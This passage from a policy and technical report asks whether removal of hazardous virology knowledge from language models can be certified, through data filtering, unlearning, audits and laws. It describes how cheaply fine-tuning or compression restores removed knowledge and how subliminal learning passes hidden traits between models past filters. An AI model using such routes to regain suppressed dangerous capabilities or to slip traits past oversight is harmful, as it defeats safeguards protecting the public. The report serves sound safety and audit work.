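A prompt can also supply the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, unless the researchers had also applied circuit breaking. But when they fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract, every defence they tested failed. They note that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, which limits how much the model helps.

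### Larger models

The invented developer's next model may be much larger, so it matters whether filtering keeps working as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They compared deleting whole documents with a finer method that replaces individual medical tokens with a placeholder.

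They measured the effect of filtering by how much less computing an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with documents deleted only matched an unfiltered model that had used about a thirtieth of the computing. With tokens deleted instead, it only matched one that had used one seven-thousandth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, and the largest filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, where Rathi works, in which filtering documents suppressed knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

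"Works better" here means in comparison with an unfiltered model of the same size. A larger filtered model can still know more than a smaller one. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which read chains of amino acids instead of words, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. For the filtered models, they removed all proteins labelled as viral from the training data. In one test, a model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein, and the ranking is compared with laboratory measurements on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones, so the filter's effect grew even though the filtered models also improved.

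The effect was also uneven, falling mainly on retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. On nine sets of measurements for proteins from the influenza family, the filter lowered the largest model's score by only 0.018. An auditor could truthfully certify that the developer removed every protein labelled as viral, but a reader of that certificate would not learn that the filter's effect differed between virus families.

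Undoing the filter was cheap again. The filtered model with 3 billion weights matched the unfiltered one at predicting viral proteins after 12 to 20 processor-hours of fine-tuning on the removed sequences, which cost $47 to $79. Most such sequences are public. Even fine-tuning a filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, raised its score on viral ones from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

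Developers already rely on such filters. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins and reported much worse predictions for viral mutations but little change elsewhere.

The studies differ on how hard filtering is to undo. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as other safeguards. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing a document filter took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many as undoing RMU. The two teams used different subjects, measures and unlearning methods, so the factor of ten should not go into a certificate for another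 developer's filter.

A developer can also combine a filter with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps on medical text that reversed the sign of the update, making the model worse at medicine. With a 1-billion-weight model, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model as with filtering alone. An auditor would find a lot of medical text in such a training record, and would have to check that the developer had used it only in the reversed steps.

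### Documents that the filter misses

No filter catches everything. O'Brien and colleagues' term list flagged about 98 per cent of a test set of dual-use papers and rewritten versions of them. If the invented developer's raw text contained 30,000 virology papers, a filter that missed 2 per cent would let 600 through.

The miss rate for web pages could be much higher. The researchers added web pages labelled by a language model to their test set, but they drew those pages from ones the term list had already flagged. A page that describes a hazardous method in everyday words would therefore never have been included. Fewer than half of the documents the list flagged in the extended test set were hazardous, so tightening the filter further would remove more ordinary biology text.

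Rathi and Radford measured how much such errors matter by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective when the classifier was fairly accurate, but more errors changed little when it was already poor. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, so a filter can have a large effect without being very accurate. A developer with a poor classifier can set a lower threshold and delete more, but the model then gets worse at everything. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls good labels at scale the critical challenge for filtering, and instead explores steering the unwanted knowledge into particular weights during training so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards.

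A filter can also work as intended and still miss relevant text, because it searches for text about a subject, whereas the developer wants to remove text that makes the model capable in that subject. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its training documents were in English, but a few contained short French quotations, and the model learned some basic French from them. A filter for French documents would have kept all of those documents.

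It is unclear how much a large model could learn from the few examples that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of filtering might reverse at some model size, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from those examples. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion weights, the size of the invented developer's model.

### Inference from scattered hints

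Even a perfect filter removes only what documents state. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact that no document contains. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on sentences that gave the distance or direction between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One sentence might say that it lies 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. Many places fit a single distance, but three distances are usually enough to locate the city. No sentence named it, yet the model could often say that it was Paris, which country it was in and what people there eat.

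The models did this without writing out any reasoning. They also worked out simple mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, and the bias of a coin from single tosses. The researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on four of the five tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all four, which suggests that the ability grows with model size. But the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 could not work out some functions at all. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether the effect matters in practice.

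The experiment is an easy case for two reasons. The model was trained on about 5,000 sentences on each unnamed city, all using the same label for it, whereas hints about a laboratory method would be fewer and less consistent. The model had also already learned about Paris and only had to connect the label to it. After good filtering, a model would have no stored description of the hazardous method and would have to assemble one from the hints, as the model did with the functions.

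Later work has found related kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky without being told they were. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts from earlier training to interpret new examples. Both papers concern behaviour, which is quite different from virology. In practice, an auditor cannot find a fact by searching the training text if the text only implies it.

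### Text written by another model

Synthetic text is also hard to filter, because the model that wrote it can pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in *Nature* in 2026 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that hinted at the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining numbers, and the student began to prefer owls too.

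Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in a Qwen model, where it was sometimes large. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, against 0.06 per cent after training on ordinary numbers. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model, and for some animals it was reversed. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so a filter of that kind would not have caught them.

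In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between models and traits. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, training a student on numbers generated by a biased teacher raised the student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3 percentage points. The rise shrank to 0.2 points when they kept the student close to its original behaviour early in training. They add that transfer has proved reliable only when teacher and student start from the same weights.

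These experiments all concern traits, such as preferences and ways of responding, and none shows that a string of numbers can carry technical knowledge. A favourite animal is one choice among a few dozen, while a laboratory method consists of many exact details, so subliminal learning is not evidence that virology can pass through a filter undetected. The more ordinary risk is still that the teacher rewords a hazardous fact and the filter misses it. But an auditor should also check whether the teacher and the audited model started from the same weights.

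### Why "filtered" says little

A developer can truthfully say it filtered its data even if it never looked for virology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering pretraining data to reduce safety risks. The steps it lists remove duplicates, sexual and similar content, and personal data, and the report leaves detection of individual harms to future versions. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how well the filtering worked.

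A process certificate for filtering would need at least these details:

1. The target: a written definition of the hazardous knowledge, with examples on both sides of the line.
2. The filter: the term list, the number of matches that flags a document, a hash of the classifier, its threshold and the length of the chunks it reads.
3. The result: the share of documents removed from each source, and the text that took their place.
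4. The miss rate: the share of known hazardous documents that the filter let through, and the kinds of documents in the test.
5. The stages: a separate entry for pretraining, annealing, instruction examples, reinforcement learning and any text that another model wrote.

Training stages matter because hazardous text is not spread evenly across them. In *Deep Ignorance*, the annealing data had only a tenth as many tokens as the main training text, but academic papers made up 23 per cent of it. A certificate that covered only the main training text would leave out the part of training richest in science.

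The miss rate is the hardest to establish. An auditor could read a random sample of the documents the filter kept. If a sample of 3,000 contains nothing hazardous, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the kept documents are hazardous. But the strong filter kept about 375 million documents of main text, so up to about 375,000 hazardous ones could remain. Lowering that limit to 1,000 hazardous documents would take a sample of more than 1.1 million with nothing hazardous in it.

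It is more practical to run the filter on hazardous documents that the developer has never seen, including papers, web pages, lecture notes, translations and paraphrases, and to report a miss rate for each kind. A filter that catches 98 per cent of papers may catch a much smaller share of forum posts, and a single average would hide the difference.

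## If an unlearning run was carried out as documented, is the knowledge gone?

Suppose the auditor has replayed all 300 steps of the hypothetical developer's unlearning run, and every checkpoint matches. The model may still contain the virology knowledge, depending on the unlearning method. With some methods, a little further training restores the knowledge, while others leave much less to recover.

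### Retraining without the data

The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the forget set. The new weights never depended on the removed text, so they contain no trace of it that further training could revive. For the invented developer, this would take another 15,400 processor-hours and produce a filtered model, with the weaknesses described in the previous section.

Chen and colleagues mention a variant that needs less computation, in which the developer splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the models trained on it. This could work for one hospital's case report. But 30,000 virology papers scattered at random would almost certainly turn up in every part, so the developer would have to retrain every model.

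### Raising the loss on the forget set

Other methods start from the trained weights. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the usual training update, and keeps raising the loss on the forget set for as long as the run lasts. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler variant whose updates shrink as the forget text becomes less likely than it was under the original weights.

Neither unlearning method has done well in recovery tests. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO tends to leave the weights at a sharp minimum, where a small change to them is enough to reverse the unlearning. Fine-tuning makes such a change, and *KUDA* (2026) notes that removed information can return even when the fine-tuning uses only text that was not targeted for removal.

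Compressing the model by storing its weights with fewer digits can also bring the knowledge back. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.32, and the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.05. Both values round to 0.30, so the change disappears. If the invented developer certifies its 16-bit weights but serves customers a compressed copy, the auditor needs to test that copy too.

### Disrupting internal representations

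RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. A related method, MLP Breaking, changes the direction of certain layers' outputs. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested both on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, about the size of the invented developer's model. They then ran Deeb and Roger's recovery test, fine-tuning on 80 per cent of the removed material and asking questions about the other 20 per cent.

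The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6 per cent. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that fine-tuning restored. CIR and MCU are two additions to the basic methods.

| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
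| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

An auditor who looked only at the scores after unlearning would rank plain RMU above the version with both additions, although plain RMU lost twice as much of its effect. RMU also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general exam, from 65.1 to 52.8 per cent, while the last method in the table lowered it only to 64.7.

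Xiao and colleagues trace the difference to the geometry of the activations. A model's activations on a passage are a long list of numbers, and across many passages they vary much more in some directions than in others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the activations along the few directions with the most variation. Many passages share these directions, so training on some of the removed material also restores the rest. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses is about

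1 − exp(−c × v × t)

where v is the variance in that direction, t is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If 10 steps reverse 90 per cent of a change in one direction, they reverse only about 2 per cent of a change in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU therefore removes the high-variance directions from the activations before it calculates the unlearning loss. CIR does something similar to the gradients.

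By this formula, an attacker who trains 100 times as long still gets the knowledge back. Xiao and colleagues also argue that recovery in the low-variance directions stays unreliable however long the attacker trains, but their argument relies on the same simplified model. Their best result is encouraging, though they invented the method themselves.

### Distilling into a fresh model

A developer can also replace the old weights without reusing the old training targets. In distillation, a new "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's predictions. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use an unlearned model as the teacher.

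They first showed why the student's starting weights matter. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, treating Korean as the knowledge to remove, and trained a clean model on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the clean model's predictions on both languages until the two models were almost indistinguishable. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the clean model. A student that started from random weights and copied the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model.

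In this case, a test of outputs alone would have found near-perfect agreement with a clean model and missed a large difference in how quickly the knowledge returned.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the clean teacher with models that had been through ordinary unlearning. Students with random starting weights again relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The method still needs a teacher that has unlearned well. In an arithmetic version of the experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division, an RMU teacher still solved 6.8 per cent of such problems, while a better teacher solved 1.3 per cent. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the other students.

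Training a student from random weights costs about as much as retraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old weights the student loses, from none at 0 to all at 1. Larger values give more resistance but require more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. For the invented developer, that would be 9,200 to 12,300 processor-hours, compared with about 35 for its 300 steps. The method would require the developer to label only a tiny fraction of its data, but filtering takes so few resources that retraining on filtered text may still be the better choice. The whole run would also be harder for the auditor to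 replay than 300 steps.

### Methods with a formal guarantee

Some methods come with a mathematical proof. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use a definition that compares the unlearned model with one that never depended on the forget set. Training and unlearning both involve chance, so each produces a range of possible models. For any set S of possible models, the method must satisfy

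P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(comparison model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Retraining from scratch achieves ε = 0 and δ = 0. Suppose 10 per cent of comparison models would answer a certain virology question correctly. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, at most about 27 per cent of unlearned models could do so. With ε = 10, the limit is above 100 per cent, so the guarantee says nothing about that question.

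The comparison model can differ from an ordinary retrained one. Koloskova and colleagues mainly use a model that was trained without the forget set and then put through the same unlearning procedure, so it also has any damage the procedure causes.

Many proofs concern a correction called a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss on the remaining data to estimate where training without the forget set would have ended. In the toy model with one weight, training on 2, 4 and 9 gives a weight of 5. To remove the 4, the developer calculates the slope on the remaining numbers, 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, and divides it by the curvature, which is 1. Subtracting the result from the weight of 5 gives 5.5, exactly the average of 2 and 9.

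This works because the toy model's loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss has many dips and ridges, so the same correction may move the weights to the wrong place. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common fix, which adds a constant to the curvature so that the calculation treats the loss as a bowl near the current weights. The proof then depends on further conditions. For example, *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves its guarantee only if the run ends within a set distance of the best weights for the remaining data. An auditor who replays every step of a large language model's run still can't tell whether it meets this condition, because nobody knows where those weights are.

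Koloskova and colleagues avoid such assumptions by adding noise. In one version of their method, each step trains on the remaining data, scales the weights down if their total length exceeds a limit, and adds a random number to every weight. Each step makes it harder to tell where the weights started. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, so it also covers neural networks.

The difficulty is the amount of noise. For the simplest scheme, which adds it all at once, the standard deviation for each weight is

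σ = C × √(8 × ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε close to 1 and δ at one in a million, the noise on each weight is about 10.6 times C. Across 7 billion weights, the noise vector would be almost 900,000 times as long as the weight vector. Under the formula for noisy fine-tuning, using 300 steps would reduce the noise on each weight to slightly under half of C per step, but each step's noise vector would still be tens of thousands of times as long as the weight vector. The invented developer would in effect erase its model and have to rebuild it from the remaining text. The method has worked on much smaller networks, but *SoK* still calls the non-convex loss of modern networks a key barrier to certified unlearning.

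A developer could instead train the original model with differential privacy, which adds noise throughout training, and would then need no separate unlearning. But a guarantee of ε for one document weakens to kε for k documents. At an ε of 0.01 per paper, 30,000 virology papers would have an ε of 300, which is too large to be useful.

### What the remaining data still teaches

Even with ε = 0, the unlearned model would lack only the knowledge that the comparison model lacks, and the comparison model still learns from any relevant papers outside the forget set. Koloskova and colleagues say their work concerns removing data points, which they distinguish from removing a topic such as Harry Potter.

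*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* shows how much the result can depend on the remaining data. It reports an experiment in which an image classifier was trained to sort photographs into 100 classes and then made to forget 4,500 of the photographs. When these were chosen at random, the model still classified about 59 per cent of them correctly after either of two common unlearning methods, slightly more than the 53 or 54 per cent for photographs it had never seen. The remaining photographs of apples, for example, had taught it what apples look like. When the forgotten photographs came mostly from classes that the remaining data lacked, accuracy on them fell to about 3 per cent.

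For hazardous virology, deleting a few papers would resemble the random choice, and deleting the whole subject would be closer to removing a class.

### Auditing the algorithm

Besides testing one finished model, an auditor can study the unlearning algorithm by running it many times on data the auditor controls. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (July 2026) does this to find out how large ε actually is. The procedure for the 4,500 photographs is as follows.

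1. The auditor picks half of the photographs at random, trains a model on them together with the other data, and has the algorithm unlearn that half.
2. From the unlearned model's outputs, the auditor names 1,500 photographs that were probably in the chosen half and 1,500 that probably weren't, and passes on the rest.
3. The auditor counts the correct guesses, repeats everything ten times and takes the average.

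Before this, the auditor uses 50 practice runs to learn what traces to look for. If the unlearning were perfect, the auditor would average 1,500 correct guesses out of 3,000. A formula converts any excess into a lower bound on ε that holds with 95 per cent confidence. The table gives the bounds for three methods. In one test, on text, the model learned to write like Shakespeare's characters and then had to forget some of the roles.

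| Method | Photographs chosen at random | Photographs chosen by class | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Newton-style correction with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

An ε of 80 allows a factor of more than 10³⁴, so these methods fall far short of a useful guarantee on the photographs. But the figure covers all of the forgotten photographs together, and faint traces of thousands of them can add up to an ε this large. It also does not measure capability. In the split by class, after fine-tuning, the model recognised almost none of the forgotten photographs, but the auditor could still tell which ones it had trained on.

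For noisy fine-tuning with the full noise, the lower bound was about 0 at every setting, even where the proof allowed an ε of 100,000. This result can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the two tests were not equally sensitive. Certified methods limit how much any photograph can affect the result, so the researchers grouped the photographs into six batches of 750 to make the traces easier to find. There are only 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, so even if the auditor had guessed every batch correctly in all 100 runs, the formula would have given a bound of only about 3.2. The result shows that the auditor did little better than chance, but it cannot show that ε was anywhere near 0.

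The researchers ran further tests on simple convex problems to see how much their method misses. In one, the method gave a lower bound on ε of 2.5, while the proven upper bound was 10. A low result from the method may therefore only mean that the auditor's guesses were poor.

### When a certified method fails

The largest value in the table is for the Newton-style correction, which comes with a certificate. The proof behind the certificate assumes a convex loss, and the image classifier's loss isn't convex. After the correction, the model still recognised 67 per cent of the forgotten photographs, against 51 per cent of new ones, so the certificate alone would have misled a reader.

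Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*. They tested ten methods on six datasets, including news articles and medical images. Methods based on curvature failed to remove the data even when they were formally certified. Methods that deliberately worsen the model's fit to the forget set also failed, and mainly damaged the model's performance.

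This is compatible with the good results for noisy fine-tuning, because "certified" covers proofs with very different assumptions. The proof for noisy fine-tuning holds for any loss, so it applies to a neural network. A proof that requires a convex loss guarantees nothing about the result when the method is used on a neural network, whose loss is not convex. An auditor who reads "certified" in a developer's log therefore has to check that the model meets each of the proof's assumptions.

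The two audits disagree about plain fine-tuning on the remaining data, which Ye and colleagues count among the methods that can work. The most likely reason is that they set different standards. The July audit used dozens of models trained on chosen data and added up faint traces of thousands of photographs. Ye and colleagues designed a practical test that avoids training many comparison models, and it probably lets such traces pass. A hospital that wants no influence left has reason to prefer the July standard. Neither audit measured whether a dangerous skill comes back after fine-tuning.

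Weaker tests of a single model also tend to make unlearning look more effective than it is. Many check whether the model treats a forgotten example like one it has never seen. Sun, Wei and Zou (2026), in *SMI*, argue that forgotten and never-seen examples produce different internal features, so an example can escape detection without having been forgotten. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) describes a related problem with tests that judge all examples by one standard, and reports that tests fitted to each example are stricter. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* used a strict test of this kind and could still detect supposedly unlearned texts in language models with very high confidence.

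*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) trains the model so that its responses to the forget set differ clearly before and after unlearning. An auditor with internal access can then check for the difference. This could help confirm that a run took place, but a developer can create that difference without making the knowledge harder to recover.

### How far a method's record carries over

Thudi and colleagues concluded that the only claim an auditor can check is that the developer used a particular algorithm. The hypothetical developer's verified log is therefore only as good a sign of removal as the test results for that algorithm, which vary with the model and the settings.

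A log that records only the unlearning method and the number of people to be forgotten isn't enough to establish whether the knowledge is gone. Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent to try to make a Llama 3 model forget famous people, and always asked about the same ten. With 30 people in the forget set, the score for the model's answers fell from 0.794 to 0.274. With only ten, it was 0.796 afterwards, almost unchanged. On the smaller Phi-3 model, the same method with 30 people raised the score from 0.629 to 0.774.

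How well unlearning works also depends on the subject, and it can depend on a single setting. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning restored 90 per cent of what RMU had removed in cybersecurity but 62 per cent in biology. In the July audit, the bound for one method that alternates ordinary training with gradient ascent went from 0 to 66 when the researchers did four ordinary steps between ascent steps instead of one.

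Model size is the biggest obstacle to applying these results to the hypothetical developer's model. The distillation results come from models with about 100 million weights, one-seventieth as many as the developer's model has, and the July audit used a small image classifier and a small text model. Of the experiments in this section, only those on Llama models used models close to the developer's in size.

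### Validating a method in advance

An auditor could rely on the log alone only if somebody had already tested the method on models similar to the developer's. The settings must be fixed beforehand, including the learning rate, the number of steps and the rule for choosing the forget set. Otherwise the developer could tune them until one model passed.

The number of trials needed depends on how reliable the method must be. If 20 independent runs all pass a recovery test, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the method fails less than about 14 per cent of the time. Lowering that limit to below 5 per cent requires 59 passes in a row. The runs should use different random seeds and remove different facts, because passes on nearly identical cases would show little about how the method performs on others.

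Repeating the July audit on the invented developer's model would take 60 rounds of training and unlearning. Each round would use 15,400 processor-hours at $2 an hour, so the audit would cost about $1.8 million. The version for certified methods needs 50 practice runs for each of the 20 ways to choose the batches, plus 100 runs for the test itself. Those 1,100 runs would cost about $34 million.

A cheaper design would start every trial from the same pretrained model, teach it invented facts in 300 steps and then remove them in another 300. Sixty trials would take about 4,200 processor-hours and cost around $8,400. But facts a model has just learned may be stored differently in its weights from virology it learned throughout pretraining. A few trials that remove knowledge from pretraining, with models that never had it for comparison, would show whether the results for invented facts also apply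 to that knowledge.

Each trial also needs people who try hard to bring the knowledge back, preferably people who didn't design the method. They should fine-tune the model on related and unrelated text at several learning rates, and test compressed copies. The published result should state the model sizes, subjects and settings for which the method passed, along with the attacks it withstood. If somebody later finds a stronger attack, the validation no longer holds for any model whose certificate relied on it, even though the models' logs are still accurate.

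## Do laws and developers' disclosures rest on records or on test results?

A law can require a developer to keep training records, show them to someone, or have someone verify them. As of October 2026, the European Union requires developers to keep documentation and show it on request, and its officials may also test a model. From 2028, Illinois will require independent audits to check whether a company follows the state's rules and its own safety plan. None of the laws described here requires a certificate of knowledge removal or gives one any legal effect.

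### Keeping and showing records in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires both records and test results from providers of general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, every provider must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and give the results of its evaluation. The provider must hand it over if national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's department for these models, ask for it.

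This documentation can be much less detailed than a training transcript. Article 53 requires a description of the training process but doesn't mention checkpoints, seeds or hashes. A developer could accurately describe its filter in a few pages without having anything an auditor could replay.

Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The European Commission supplied a form for this in July 2025, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Anyone can read such a summary without asking the developer, but it can't establish that a particular paper was absent. A reader might learn that the developer used a large collection of biology papers, but not which of them a filter removed.

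A provider doesn't have to write the technical documentation if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. An exempt provider still has to publish the summary, and the exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the Union). The exemption is awkward for knowledge removal because anybody can fine-tune published weights to bring the knowledge back, though they can also run a recovery test on the weights.

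Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may go beyond the standard documentation and request "any additional information" it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Act covers the invented developer's model, the Commission could ask for the 1,000 checkpoints and the log of the unlearning run, as long as it could explain why it needed them. The developer could be fined for leaving its extra virology papers out of the log, but only if someone found out about them.

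However, the Commission's power to request records helps only if the records exist. A developer that deleted its checkpoints after training can truthfully say so, and Article 53 doesn't explicitly require it to have kept them. A private auditor working for a customer or a hospital can't use the Commission's power.

### When the Commission tests the model

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including assessing and reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. They must also evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a reprint of that part of the Act. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider runs these tests itself, so the Commission receives the provider's own account of them.

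The AI Office may also evaluate a model directly on two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can also check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. For ordinary compliance questions, officials therefore start with documents, probably more because testing is intrusive than because of any view about which evidence is better.

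The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets rules for such tests. It allows the Commission to request the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, along with every level of access that the provider's employees have. With the weights, the Commission's experts could run a recovery test. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the experts do. This is valuable for an audit of removed knowledge because the provider then can't collect the questions and prepare its next model for them.

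Training data and old checkpoints are not on the list. The list is open-ended, but it concerns access to the model, and lawyers could dispute whether a checkpoint from the middle of training is part of the model. An information request under Article 91 seems a safer way to get such a checkpoint. An auditor who wants to compare the weights before and after unlearning may therefore need both the power to access the model and the power to request information.

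Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security, and the law firm A&O Shearman summarises it in *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. Companies that sign must evaluate the model, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce it, for example by filtering the training data, limiting access or changing the model's behaviour. Under the code, filtering is therefore a way to reduce risk, and a record of it wouldn't replace the evaluation.

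### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), passed in 2026, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The invented developer's pretraining took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 4,300 times fewer, so the law would not cover its model. It also would not cover the models in *Deep Ignorance*, although the unfiltered ones scored well above guessing on hazardous biology. Suppose instead that a much larger company makes the same removal claim.

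From 2028, a company covered by Illinois's frontier AI safety law must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. Once a year, it must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has met these requirements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of three states with such laws to require independent audits. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

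The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. Whether this includes training records seems to depend on what the company promised. If the company states in its framework that it filters hazardous virology out of the training data, an auditor can hardly confirm this without the filter's records. If it promises only to test the finished model, it can argue that the training logs are irrelevant. So companies that promise less about their training may have less of it audited.

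The company may also require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may forbid notes and copies. The auditor could still read a term list or watch a replay on the company's computers, but could not replay a segment independently without a copy of the checkpoints and data.

In the report, the auditor states whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any important deviations and explains what information the audit used. Substantial compliance is a lenient standard for a claim of removal. A company might meet it by running its filter on 99 per cent of its documents, even if the remaining 1 per cent contained enough virology to make the claim false.

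The company must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The audit provisions don't require the same for the underlying checkpoints or training data. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, and a list of terms for finding hazardous biology could qualify as both. A customer might then read that the company complied with its framework without learning which terms its filter used.

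Even without an audit, a company faces penalties under the Act for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A company that claimed to have filtered out hazardous virology but never ran the filter would probably violate the Act. One that ran the filter and believed it worked would have a defence, because the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

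Two details limit what the law can do for removal claims. First, the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere. Much of what a filter removes comes from published papers, so the risk from a model that only repeated one of them might fall outside the definition. Second, a company has to publish a new transparency report only when it substantially modifies a model, by a standard it describes in its own framework. The company might not count 300 steps of fine-tuning as substantial, although they could restore the knowledge.

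### Voluntary audits in California and New York

California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In September 2026 it added two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that a state agency has until January 2028 to take the required steps for selecting and regulating "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems and choose the measures and methods they use. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

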